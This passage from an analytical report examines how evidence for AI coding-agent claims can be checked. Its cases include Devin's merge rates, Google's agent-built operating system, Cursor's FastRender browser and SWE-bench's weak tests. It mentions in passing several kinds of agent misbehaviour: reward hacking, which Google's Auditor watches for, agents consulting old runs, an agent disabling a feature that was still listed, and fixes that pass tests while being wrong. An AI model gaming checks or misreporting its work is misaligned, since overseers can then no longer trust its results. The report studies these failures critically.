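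| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 1,355, in Python projects with at least 100 stars | Up to November 2025 | 37.8% |
| Amplifying | 83,590, across public GitHub | August to October 2026 | 70.4% |

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, compared five agents and found that Devin was the only one whose acceptance rate rose steadily, from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks. During that time, new features made up a larger share of its tasks. Projects accept these less often than simpler work such as documentation, so the real improvement may have been greater. But projects merged only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes, against 83.0% for OpenAI's Codex and 80.4% for Cursor.

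*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports a much lower figure for an overlapping period. Both teams started from the same collection of pull requests by AI agents but filtered it differently. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked only at Python projects, and collected more pull requests from them. Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed. A company advertising Devin and a rival disparaging it could therefore each cite a respectable study.

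The newest and highest of the three figures comes from the tracking site Amplifying (2026). It covers all of public GitHub, including small projects where the same person may assign Devin a task and accept the resulting change. These figures don't show that Devin's success rate has risen from 15% to 70%, because Answer.AI counted every task it tried, while the merge rates leave out any session that a user abandoned before Devin opened a pull request. People may also correct a change before merging it, and a merged change can still contain bugs.

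Cognition has also become more specific about what Devin can do. About eighteen months after the launch, the company wrote in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* that Devin was "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution" and had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests. In November 2026, it released Devin Bots, a version that can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026).

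### Still pictures and a hint

Staged inputs can make a system look more capable even when all of its answers are real. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws, moves objects and makes gestures on a table, and a voice immediately comments on each action. The video looks like a conversation with a model that is receiving live video and speech.

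Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage, along with typed prompts. In one scene the person makes the signs for rock, paper and scissors, and the voice recognises the game. A companion post on Google's developer blog showed that the model had received pictures of the three hand signs together, a question about what the person was doing, and the hint that it was a game.

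The preparation removed much of the difficulty. To recognise the game from live video, a model has to identify the relevant moments, retain them and connect them. Google's staff had already picked out the three moments, and the hint narrowed the possible answers.

Google disclosed some of this from the start. The video's description said that Google had shortened the responses and the delay before them. It did not mention the still frames or typed prompts, which viewers could learn about only from the companion post or from Google's answers to reporters over the following days. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, then defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people could one day build with Gemini.

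This is close to the habit McDermott criticised in 1976, of treating version II of a program as if it already existed. The video went further than ordinary promotion because it misled viewers about what the model was responding to, and the note underneath corrected only the timing. Google did put the real prompts online, which is more than most presenters do. The video was a fair guide to later AI products, which now normally include live conversation about video, but it was poor evidence of what the model could do in December 2023.

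### Robots with remote operators

The most extreme form of intervention is for a person to control the system during the demonstration. At a Tesla event in California on 10 October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots walked among guests, served drinks and chatted. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots could walk without outside control, but that Tesla employees remotely oversaw many of their interactions with guests.

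A remotely operated robot still needs hands that can hold a cup without crushing it and a body that can stay upright in a crowd, so a video of one is evidence of those physical abilities. It isn't evidence that software can understand a guest's request and decide what to do about it, which is what a viewer interested in AI cares about most.

At least one guest who asked was told that a human was assisting the robot. In a video that circulated after the event, a voice from the robot says this and adds that the robot is not yet fully autonomous. People who saw only clips of robots pouring drinks were not told this, and the company made no prominent announcement at the event about which actions were autonomous.

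Tesla had handled this better nine months earlier. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of an Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's. Musk added the same day that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. It would have been better to say so in the video, but anyone who read the thread could learn within hours that the robot was not working autonomously.

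Human control is easier to hide in some settings than in others. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer worked through how 700 programmers might pretend to be an AI that writes code. The immediate obstacle was delay, because no user would believe in an AI that took 10 to 30 minutes to answer. Someone using a product live would notice that delay, but a presenter can cut it from an edited video. A human-controlled robot may show no suspicious delay, because the operator moves at the speed of a person and viewers expect a humanoid robot to do the same.

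### An hour, after a year

On 2 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, posted on X that her team had been trying since the previous year to build a system for coordinating many agents. She had given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a description of the problem, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". Many readers took this as a sign that a machine could now do in an hour what took professional engineers a year.

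Two days later Dogan added context, which the blog post *The Influentists* (2026) reproduces in part. Her team had built several versions of the system during the year. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and none was clearly best. She said that coding agents did well when people prompted them with "the best ideas that survived".

That makes the year and the hour hard to compare. During the year, the engineers had to find out which designs were worth building, while Claude Code started from what they had learned and had to produce one version. *The Influentists* adds that the result was a proof of concept, far from something a company could rely on, and that it depended on Dogan's expertise. A fairer comparison would be to time an experienced engineer building a first version from the same description. That might take days or weeks, so an hour would still be remarkable.

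An outsider would also need to see the description to judge how much the agent contributed. "Build a system that coordinates agents" leaves nearly all of the design to the model, while three paragraphs based on a year of failed versions could already answer the hardest questions.

*The Influentists* treats the case as an example of "hype first and context later" and accuses people who post such claims of wording them vaguely so that they can retreat if challenged. That seems too harsh on Dogan. Her original post mentioned that her team had considered various options and disagreed about them, and she was praising a competitor's product. She supplied the missing facts herself within two days. An expert who has spent a year on a problem may forget how much she knows when she describes it. But the effect on readers was the same as if she had meant to mislead them, and those who saw only the first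 post never got the correction.

### Testimonials in late 2026

Customer testimonials leave out the same kind of context. When Cognition (2026) announced in December 2026 that it had raised more than $3 billion, it quoted an engineer at the company Mercor on the productivity gain from using Devin: "10 to 15 times is a lower bound." The announcement does not describe the tasks, how the engineer measured productivity, or how long the same work took without Devin. A tenfold gain in writing routine code might be a much smaller gain over a whole working week if most of the week is spent on meetings, planning and checking.

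If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and an agent makes that part ten times faster, the coding takes 4% of the original week and everything else still takes 60%. The whole job then takes 64% of the original time, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as productive. An engineer could honestly report either "ten times" for the coding or "1.6 times" for the whole job.

People can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. Pinna and colleagues cite a study by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those developers used older tools, so we can't infer from the result whether today's users are slower, but their mistake shows why estimates from memory are weak evidence. Cognition's productivity research relies on such estimates. For its reference data, Cognition asked 126 users to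 look back at 258 sessions and estimate how long each completed session would have taken without Devin. This is clearly better evidence than one enthusiastic quotation because it covers many users and individual pieces of work, but nobody did the same tasks without the agent.

The announcement's business figures also lack context. Cognition reported that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen by 95% since September. This is good evidence that people use the product more, but not that Devin succeeds more often. If customers gave it twice as many tasks and its success rate stayed the same, the number of merged changes would also double. Cognition also credited Devin, which is available to 14,000 engineers at the bank Citi, with "driving 30% savings" in the bank's spending on technology vendors. To attribute the saving to Devin, a reader would need to know what else Citi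 changed and what it would have spent without the agent.

All of this is ordinary promotion. In the announcement itself, Cognition named its customers and linked the Mercor quotation and the Citi saving to pages where readers could look for more detail. Viewers of the Upwork video had no such links and had to wait a month for Brown to compare it with the job post.

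## What can be checked in Google's claim that agents built an operating system?

Brown could check Cognition's Upwork video because the job post and the code repository were public. Outsiders had less evidence to check when Google announced on 19 May 2026 that agents had built an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) described the project and accompanied version 2.0 of Antigravity, Google's app for programming with agents. The agents used a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the system they built could run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1990s shooting game Doom.

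Google reported that the work took 93 subagents (agents that other agents start to do part of a job), 15,314 model calls and more than 2.6 billion tokens. That would cost $916.92 at the prices Google charges developers. Varun Mohan, who heads Antigravity, said at Google's I/O conference the same day that the run had lasted 12 hours, according to the transcript in FindTube's *Google’s New AI Built an Entire Operating System from Scratch*. Some of the press claimed more than Google did. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) called the result "not a toy demo" but "a full OS".

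### How the team worked

Google divided the work among seven kinds of agent. The Sentinel organizes the user's request and starts the Orchestrator, which splits the job into milestones and assigns them. Explorers plan how to reach each milestone, and Workers write the code and run the tests. Reviewers check the design, Critics try to break the result, and the Auditor looks for reward hacking.

Two mechanisms keep a long run going. A model can take in only so much text at once, so after starting a certain number of subagents, the Orchestrator writes the state of the project to files, starts a successor with the same goals and shuts down. Agents can also get stuck, for example in an endless loop, so a timer checks the files in which they record their progress. If an agent's file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel stops that agent and starts a new one. Google does not say whether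 its figure of 93 includes these replacements.

Outsiders can learn little from totals like these about how the team worked. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) calculated that the agents made about one call every three seconds. Since 15,314 calls of three seconds each would fill 12.7 hours, it concluded that the agents had mostly taken turns. But three seconds is the average time between the start of one call and the start of the next, not the length of a call. If each call took 30 seconds, about ten would have been running at any moment. A log with times would show whether the agents took turns or worked in parallel.

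### The claims and the missing evidence

The same week, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published a critique pointing out that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Some of them had also worked on the reliability study. The table includes most of the critique's objections and a few others.

| Claim | What Google disclosed | What was missing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
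| The agents worked from a single prompt | The prompt was "high-level"; the set-up involved "many thousands of lines" | The prompt and the team's standing instructions | Both texts, as they stood when the run began |
| No human corrected them | No "guidance or corrections" after the prompt; automatic restarts | Any approvals or manual restarts; the number of earlier runs | The full trajectory and a list of all runs |
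| They wrote the system from scratch | The project started empty; agents in an earlier run had used old conversations | Whether the agents could search the web; a comparison with public code | The source code and the trajectory, for copying; neither can rule out memorised patterns |
| It cost $916.92 | Model calls, input tokens and total tokens | A breakdown of the other tokens; the cost of earlier runs and staff time | An itemised bill for every run, and a record of staff hours |
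| The system works | Videos, a stage demonstration and a list of missing features | The code, the test results and a copy to try | The source code, the tests and a copy that others can start up |

### One prompt or thousands of lines?

Google stressed that the operating system came "from a single prompt". Later in the same post, it wrote, "We won't pretend that this was just a couple lines of prompts", and added that "it ended up being many thousands of lines". Rabanser and colleagues take those lines to be the prompt for the operating system, so they call the single-prompt claim misleading. If they are right, people may have worked out much of the design before the agents started.

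The lines could also be the team's standing instructions, which tell a Reviewer how to review and an Orchestrator when to hand over. The wording fits this reading better. The sentence comes under the heading "The General Setup", just after Google offers to explain its approach to "orchestrating these agent teams", so "this" most naturally means the orchestration. Google then lists the existing Antigravity features it reused and the seven roles. "High-level" would also be an odd description of a request several thousand lines long.

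Even if this reading is correct, the phrase "a single prompt" leaves out a lot of preparation. The standing instructions are part of the scaffold, and Google may have improved them by watching earlier agent teams fail at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues also raise this possibility and ask whether the scaffold would do as well on other complex software. Google says its agent teams also built a photo editor, a messaging app, a collaboration platform and a playable version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. This suggests the instructions were not only about operating systems. But Google gives few details of these projects, and for AlphaZero it claims "minimal human input" rather than none.

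If Google published the prompt, readers could check whether it is thousands of lines long, as Rabanser and colleagues understood from the post. If it is only a paragraph, the thousands of lines must have been instructions for the team.

### The second prompt on stage

Mohan's demonstration also raises the question of whether the agents built everything the single prompt asked for. On the new operating system, he ran a small program that sends a locomotive across the screen, but Doom did not work. He said the system was "missing some necessary video and keyboard drivers", the software that lets it use a screen and a keyboard. He pasted in a prompt he had prepared, Antigravity wrote over 100 lines of code, and Doom ran. Yet Google's post lists video and keyboard drivers among the things it had asked the agents to build from the single prompt.

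Google may have removed the drivers so that Mohan had something to fix in front of the audience, or he may have shown a version from a different run. The single prompt may instead have produced a system that could not run Doom until somebody asked for the drivers. The single-prompt claim would then be false for the part of the demonstration people were most likely to remember. Engadget's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) adds to the confusion by describing "a Doom clone Antigravity coded" for the system. The project's version history would show when the drivers appeared and which prompt led to them.

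### Human help and earlier runs

Google says the agents had "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". This rules out someone telling a Worker how to fix a bug, but may not rule out someone approving a command or restarting the team after a crash. The Next Web reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash can pause to ask the user for a decision or permission. In the version for subscribers, a team that runs out of credit stops until the user buys more and tells it to continue. These would all be human interventions, though not guidance or corrections in the ordinary sense. Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defined its standard or said whether the final run needed any manual restarts, approvals or fixes.

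They also object that Google did not say how many tries the task took. Google's post does show that the reported run was not the first. The first time the agents completed the operating system, they did it "suspiciously quickly". The team found that the agents had been consulting conversations from past runs, which the team had forgotten to clear. It added safeguards, and a "fresh run" then produced the system Google announced.

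This account implies at least four runs: two or more past runs, the one that drew on them, and the fresh run Google reported. There may have been many more. Google also doesn't say whether the fresh run was the team's first attempt after adding the safeguards or the first success in several attempts.

Outsiders could not have discovered the flaw from the finished product, because an operating system assembled from old conversations may start up and run Doom just as well. Google's team noticed because it knew how long the job should take and could see what the agents had read. To its credit, it then reran the task and disclosed what had happened, rather than announcing the faster run.

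Google is less clear about how it fixed the problem. The only safeguard it then describes in detail is the Auditor, which inspects code for hard-coded test answers and imitations of working features. That check is useful, but it would not catch working code copied from an old conversation. The word "fresh" suggests that the team also cleared the old conversations this time. A trajectory would confirm this by showing every file the agents opened.

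### From scratch

At the conference, Mohan said that the agents "wrote every line of code". Google itself asked whether the result was "real intelligence or just regurgitation", since many students build a simple operating system during their degree and many examples are public. To address that doubt, it set the agents the AlphaZero task. But AlphaZero comes from a famous published paper, so success on that task doesn't rule out copying in either project.

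Rabanser and colleagues note that Google reported no attempt to look for copying. A reviewer with the source code could search public operating systems for long matching passages. With the trajectory, the reviewer could also see whether an agent had downloaded any of that code. Neither method would settle whether the model relied on patterns memorised in training, which Rabanser and colleagues think could make this task relatively easy for agents. To find out, Google would need to set a task with fewer public solutions.

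### What the $916.92 covers

Google deserves credit for giving an exact cost, which many of the projects in Kapoor and colleagues' survey did not. The figure covers the computing for one run but not the earlier runs or the time people spent writing and improving the team's instructions. If there were four runs and each cost the same, the computing would come to about $3,700, which is still cheap for an operating system.

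Outsiders can't recompute the bill, because Google gave the number of input tokens (339 million) but did not divide the other 2.3 billion among output, "thinking" and cached text, which the model has already processed and costs much less to reuse. This also makes cost comparisons with other models unreliable. MCP Directory endorses an online commenter's estimate that the same work would have cost $65,000 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate applies that model's output price, $25 per million tokens, to every token. Google's average was about 35 cents per million, which suggests that most of its tokens were cached.

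### What running Doom shows

Google acknowledged that the code was worse than what veteran developers would write, and that the system lacked features such as floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimal numbers) and sandboxing, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. So the phrase "barebones functional" from Google's post describes the system better than The Next Web's "a full OS".

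Running Doom is also an easy test for an operating system. In the Hacker News discussion *Google I/O*, a commenter called lacewing pointed out that the original game ran on MS-DOS, which gave it little more than access to files and the keyboard. Lacewing thought a person could write that much in a weekend. Google's agents did considerably more if they wrote working memory management and drivers, but a game can run on an operating system that lacks basic protections. *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* describes a hobby project that runs Doom although it has no memory protection and "any program can do anything".

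The code for VibeOS is public, along with its history and notes from the working sessions. The project took about a month, and its developer had to break the work into small steps and catch Claude's recurring mistakes. VibeOS therefore supports a much weaker claim of autonomy than Google's, but readers can check it.

A public copy also lets people find out that a claim is false. Tom's Hardware reported that when a YouTuber called Tirimid installed Vib-OS, a different AI-written system whose main features were supposed to include running Doom, the game didn't work. Google's system did run Doom on stage, but testers with their own copy could try programs that Google had not chosen or see what happens when one crashes.

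### Access to the same agents

Google let subscribers to its $200-a-month plan start what it called the "exact same agent team orchestration" by typing /teamwork-preview. It extended the feature to all paid plans on 4 June (Mohan, 2026). This is more access than most presenters offer, and it lets customers find out whether the agent team is useful for their own work.

In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber called Desmack described asking the team of agents to reorganise a complicated program for running language models. The team produced about 50 text files of plans and reports, spent most of its time running tests and reconsidering its decisions, and made little progress. Antigravity's ordinary mode then completed the job from the same instructions. One user's account of one task is weak evidence of how often the feature fails, but it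 suggests that a larger team isn't always better.

Subscribers cannot verify the original run by using the feature themselves. Without Google's prompt, they cannot give the agents the same task, and the model and the team's instructions may have changed since May. Even with the same prompt, a successful repeat would show that the feature can build an operating system, but not whether anyone helped the agents the first time, and a failed repeat might be due to bad luck.

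No one seems to have publicly tried to repeat the run, and Google does not appear to have released the code. When Google (2026) announced newer results from the agent teams on 31 August, it did not mention the May system. Some of the newer results are much easier to check, including a mathematical proof verified in Lean and improvements that the maintainers of Eigen, a public software library, had accepted. Anyone can inspect the Eigen changes, but they do not show how much help the agents had.

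### Does it still count as evidence?

Despite their criticisms, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the experiment adds to "the mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, "making progress without getting stuck or confused". A reader objected in the comments on their critique that Google had released too little to support this conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues had themselves just explained that nobody outside Google knew what work went into the result.

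Google built a timer to restart agents that hang and an Auditor to catch agents that cheat, which suggests that it expected both problems. At best, the run is evidence that a team of agents can finish even when some of them get stuck, which is a weaker claim than "without getting stuck". Outsiders can't check how much of the recovery was automatic.

The evidence is weak, but Google is unlikely to have invented the whole thing, since it gave exact figures, showed a working system on stage and admitted to an embarrassing earlier run. Other projects also make the claim more plausible. Cursor had already published the code of a browser built by its agents, and Anthropic had done the same for a C compiler. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, a later blog post written in the voice of an AI model, describes how Claude Fable 5 wrote a kernel of about 5,100 lines that started up in an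 emulator and passed its own tests. That kernel could not yet run external programs, and another model spent eight days extending it, but it makes it easier to believe that agents could build a basic operating system in 12 hours.

For the same reason, Google's announcement should not change many minds about whether agents can work for this long. People who accept the earlier cases will have expected something like it, and people who suspect that builders help their agents without disclosing it will find nothing in the post to rule that out.

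## What can reviewers learn from the code an agent wrote?

Google did not publish the code of its operating system, but Cursor published the code of FastRender, the web browser its agents wrote, when it announced the project in January 2026. Two days later a programmer reported that the published version would not build, and three days after that another programmer had a newer version running. Outsiders could discover both facts only because Cursor had published the code.

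The table lists the main checks reviewers can do when an agent's code is public. Building a program means turning its source code into something a computer can run, and a commit is one saved change to the code.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does it build? | Takes a named version and follows the instructions on a clean computer | Whether the program does anything useful |
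| Does it run? | Tries simple inputs that the presenter did not choose | How it copes with harder ones |
| Does it pass outside tests? | Runs tests or speed measurements that its author did not choose | Faults that those tests miss |
| Which libraries does it use? | Reads the list of libraries and traces what each one does in the program | Who or what wrote the rest |
| Does it resemble existing code? | Searches public projects for long matching passages | Patterns the model memorised and reworded |
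| Is it secure and maintainable? | Attacks it, reads it and measures its structure | Faults nobody looked for |
| What does its history show? | Reads the commits for failures, repairs and human edits | Work done before the first commit or outside the project |

### Does the browser build?

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that Cursor had set its agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch" and that they had written over a million lines of code in close to a week. His post included a video and a link to the code, but no build instructions. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a stronger claim on X. He wrote, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," according to a commenter who quoted his post in pavlov's thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Truell added that it "kind of works" and that simple websites appeared "quickly and largely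 correctly".

embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported what happened when a reader tried to build the program. The attempt stopped with 34 errors. The critic, who posts on Hacker News as embedding-shape, then ran the standard error check for Rust, the browser's programming language, on each of the last 100 commits. None passed. The project's automatic checks had also been failing, and Cursor had not marked any version as one that worked. embedding-shapes proposed a modest minimum for anyone who claims to have built a browser: it should compile and display a trivial web page.

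The critic was right about the published version but went too far in suggesting that the browser had apparently never been able to build. Lin later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits cover six minutes. Even if the agents had spread the project's nearly 30,000 commits evenly over the week, 100 would cover little more than half an hour. Commenters in pavlov's thread also pointed to a programmer who got the browser to compile after two hours of repairs, although some pages reportedly took a minute to load. Another commenter had read that the code compiled about an hour before Cursor's announcement, but hadn't noted where.

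The broken commits resulted from how Cursor ran the agents. When the system required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop all work, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore let the agents commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. He concluded that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, a copy of the code that an agent regularly cleans up for release. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but Cursor announced the result before it had made a clean copy. It could have prevented most of the confusion by naming one version that worked.

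### Does it run?

Lin replied to the critics by publishing a newer snapshot that fixed the build, and instructions followed. Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on a Mac and got "a working browser window". Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but it showed several closing quotation marks where there should have been one. He was very impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

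So Truell's "kind of works" was fair for the repaired version, but his list of features was less reliable. It included "a custom JS VM", the part of a browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. A commenter in pavlov's thread posted a screenshot of FastRender on Acid3, a public browser test, showing a message to turn JavaScript on. Willison (2026) confirmed a few days later, in an interview titled *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that JavaScript was off. The engine was not working yet, and one of the agents had decided to disable it. The browser could still show GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN without it, a little slowly. A reviewer who only read the code would have found a JavaScript engine and might have counted it as a working feature.

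By then the story had reached far more people than the corrections. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that Truell's post had over 6 million views. Its headline said that the agents had built and run a browser for a week "with no human help". The article appeared a week after the critic's post and called the browser buggy and incomplete, but did not mention the failed builds. Public code protects readers only if someone tries it before they form an opinion, and trying this code took two hours of repairs, much longer than it takes to repeat a headline.

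### Was it "from scratch"?

Programmers usually use libraries, which are collections of code written by other people. A Rust project lists its libraries in a file that anyone can read. Readers of FastRender's file found that it listed parts of Servo, an existing open-source browser engine. pavlov concluded that the experiment had produced "nothing more than a non-functional wrapper for Servo".

That conclusion was wrong, because a list of libraries does not show how much work each one does. In the discussion of Wilson's reply, another commenter found that the program used Servo's code for splitting HTML into pieces and matching style rules to parts of a page, along with some low-level structures. A library called Taffy handled two of the page layout methods. The project had its own code for other layout methods, drawing, and the internal model of the page.

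The phrase "from scratch" was still too strong. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, and suggested that a project could fairly use any library that other major browsers use, such as Skia for graphics or HarfBuzz for shaping text. Taffy would not qualify, because the major browsers have their own code for those layout methods. Willison also thought Taffy might go against the project's goal.

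The agents had chosen almost all the libraries themselves. One of them added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed an engine to work with while other agents were still writing the project's own. Lin attributed the extra libraries to an oversight in the instructions, which required a browser built from scratch but did not list libraries to avoid. He listed the forbidden libraries for a later run and says this corrected the problem.

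A commenter in pavlov's thread quotes Lin as saying that the project contained a copy of his personal JavaScript parser, the code that works out the structure of a JavaScript program. Reusing your own code is normal in software, but a viewer who hears that agents wrote a browser from scratch will not expect it to include a parser written by a human engineer.

### Did the agents copy existing code?

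Agents can also copy code without listing it as a library. A commenter in the same thread compared a short function from FastRender with one from Servo. The two had the same name and explanatory comment, and did nearly the same thing. This is weak evidence of large-scale copying, because the function only reports one setting, and programmers who follow the same web standards will often write such functions alike. Longer passages that shared unusual choices or mistakes would be much stronger evidence.

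Someone who knows the original code well can better judge whether an agent copied it. GoAWK's developer, whose program runs scripts in the text-processing language AWK, wrote in pavlov's thread that he recognised his own code in a similar program another developer had made with language models. As far as he knew, GoAWK had been the only program of its kind in the language Go, so a model had just one example to learn from. Several browser engines are public, and copying from a mixture of them would be harder to recognise.

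Reviewers can also learn from the notes agents leave with their code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who read the agents' planning documents and concluded that they had used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides. Following existing designs makes the project weaker evidence that agents can design a browser without such guides, though it is different from copying code, and human engineers do it too.

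### Could anyone maintain it?

Software Improvement Group, a company that sells tools for measuring code quality, gave FastRender 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depend on one another so closely that changing one is likely to break another.

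These scores come from an automatic analysis of the code's structure. The company did not test whether the browser displays pages correctly, and it has an interest in finding that AI-written code needs measuring. Still, the finding fits Lin's own account that the first simple version had an architecture unfit for a full browser, and that he later had the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. Low maintainability matters less in an experiment that Cursor never meant anyone to use, but it is a serious problem if someone cites the experiment as proof that agents can replace a software team, since teams spend years changing what they have built.

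Software Improvement Group also estimated that people would need 110 years of combined work to write that much code. This estimate is a misleading measure of the value of what the agents produced, as the critic who had found the 34 errors soon showed. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, spent three days directing a single agent, which produced a browser in 20,000 lines with no Rust libraries. When Willison tried it on his blog, one image was missing, but everything else was in the right place. FastRender attempts far more of what a browser does, but most of its code was evidently unnecessary for displaying a simple page.

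### How big was it, and what did it cost?

Published figures for FastRender's size differ by a factor of three, and figures for the number of tokens its agents used differ by a factor of several thousand.

| Source | Lines of code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, in the announcement | Over 1 million | "Trillions" |
| Truell, on X | Over 3 million | Not in the quoted post |
| Willison, 27 January | About 1.6 million, in Rust | Not given |
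| Software Improvement Group, February | Over 3 million | 10 to 20 trillion, an estimate |
| Kapoor and colleagues, May | Over 1 million | About 3 billion |

The different line counts may all be right, because the agents kept adding code and one person may count only Rust while another includes comments, test files or copied libraries. Anyone with the code can check a count by recounting, if the source specifies which version it counted and what it included.

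Reviewers can't tell from the finished code how many tokens the agents used, but a screenshot in Willison's interview allows a rough check. It shows one group of about 120 agents that had worked on page styles for 46 hours. Their token counter stood at 13.4 billion, more than four times the figure Kapoor and colleagues give for the whole browser. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents, the peak number Lin mentioned, would have used about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week.

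So 3 billion tokens looks much too low. 10 to 20 trillion looks too high for a single week, although the screenshot comes from a later run and the earlier one may have used tokens faster. Lin's "trillions" may also include other runs. The difference matters because Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at $10,000 to $50,000, while Software Improvement Group puts it at several million dollars. A small company could repeat the experiment at the lower price, but hiring engineers starts to look like a serious alternative at the higher one.

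### What does the commit history show?

A project's history records every commit with a time and an author's name. The critics used FastRender's history to show that the code was broken at launch and that the first commit to pass the error check dated from the early hours of 16 January, California time.

Reviewers had less success finding out who had repaired the project. On Hacker News, a critic asked Wilson what he had done after people failed to build it, and questioned who had really made certain commits. The critic also asked how much of the code the agents had written on their own and how much people had steered. Lin later wrote that the system had made "the vast majority" of the commits, which implies that people made some. The author name on a commit doesn't prove who made it, because engineers and agents can commit under each other's names.

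### A compiler and "Hello world"

Anthropic's C compiler, which Carlini's agents worked on for two weeks, did better on tests than Cursor's browser, and its code was also public. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it passed nearly all of GCC's torture tests and compiled the Linux kernel, the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg, and the game Doom. Other people wrote these programs long before the experiment, so Anthropic could not have designed them to suit its compiler.

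Yet the first entry in the project's public list of problems is titled "Hello world does not compile". "Hello world", which only prints a greeting, is traditionally the first program a beginner writes, so the title was easy for critics to use against the project.

A compiler can build the Linux kernel and still fail on "Hello world". Besides translating C correctly, a compiler has to find files on the user's computer, such as the standard library, which contains the instructions for printing text. "Hello world" relies on those files, while the Linux kernel includes nearly all the code it needs. A compiler that looks for the files in the wrong folder will fail on "Hello world" even if it can translate much harder programs. A reviewer can test this explanation by telling the compiler where the files are. If the program then works, the fault is in the set-up, which is annoying for users but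 is weak evidence of whether agents can write a compiler.

The list of problems is still informative. Carlini's agents could use test results to find and fix mistakes, so high scores on established tests may partly reflect work aimed at those tests. Nobody had prepared the compiler for a stranger's computer. The more serious limit appeared during the project, when the code reached around 100,000 lines and the agents' bug fixes began to break features that had worked before. A team that wanted to keep developing the compiler would run into that problem every day.

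Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the compiler and the browser are both strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the result is good enough for everyday use. The compiler produces inefficient code, which is another reason to doubt that it is good enough.

Claims about speed are especially easy to check when the code is public. GoAWK's author also tried a text-searching library whose developer advertised it as "up to 3-3000x+ faster" than the standard one. He was impressed at first, but wrote in pavlov's thread that "it all fell apart" when he ran his own measurements. He filed a complaint, which the developer closed after some updates. Another user later reported that the library was slower than the standard one in their tests.

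### Why passing tests is not enough

Examples like these do not show how often code passes its tests but is still wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on SWE-bench, where each task comes with the human developers' fix and a set of tests. An agent's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests.

In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers, x and y, was supposed to handle missing values. One agent's fix dropped the missing values from each column separately. It passed because the benchmark's test removed x and y from the same rows, which left the columns the same length. When only an x was missing, the columns had different lengths and the function stopped with an error. A user with ordinary, untidy data would probably have hit that error quickly.

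To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for about $1.60 per task. They ran each new test on the human fix and on agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The team also repaired the script that reads the test results, which had often mistaken other text for the name of a test.

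| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks whose tests were too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Agents' fixes that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| All wrong fixes found, including through the repaired script | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Some tasks appear in both sets, so 36 different tasks had weak tests. OpenAI created the Verified set by having 93 professional developers check the tasks, but they missed the weak tests in 26 of them. Even experienced people evidently find it hard to judge whether tests cover everything that matters.

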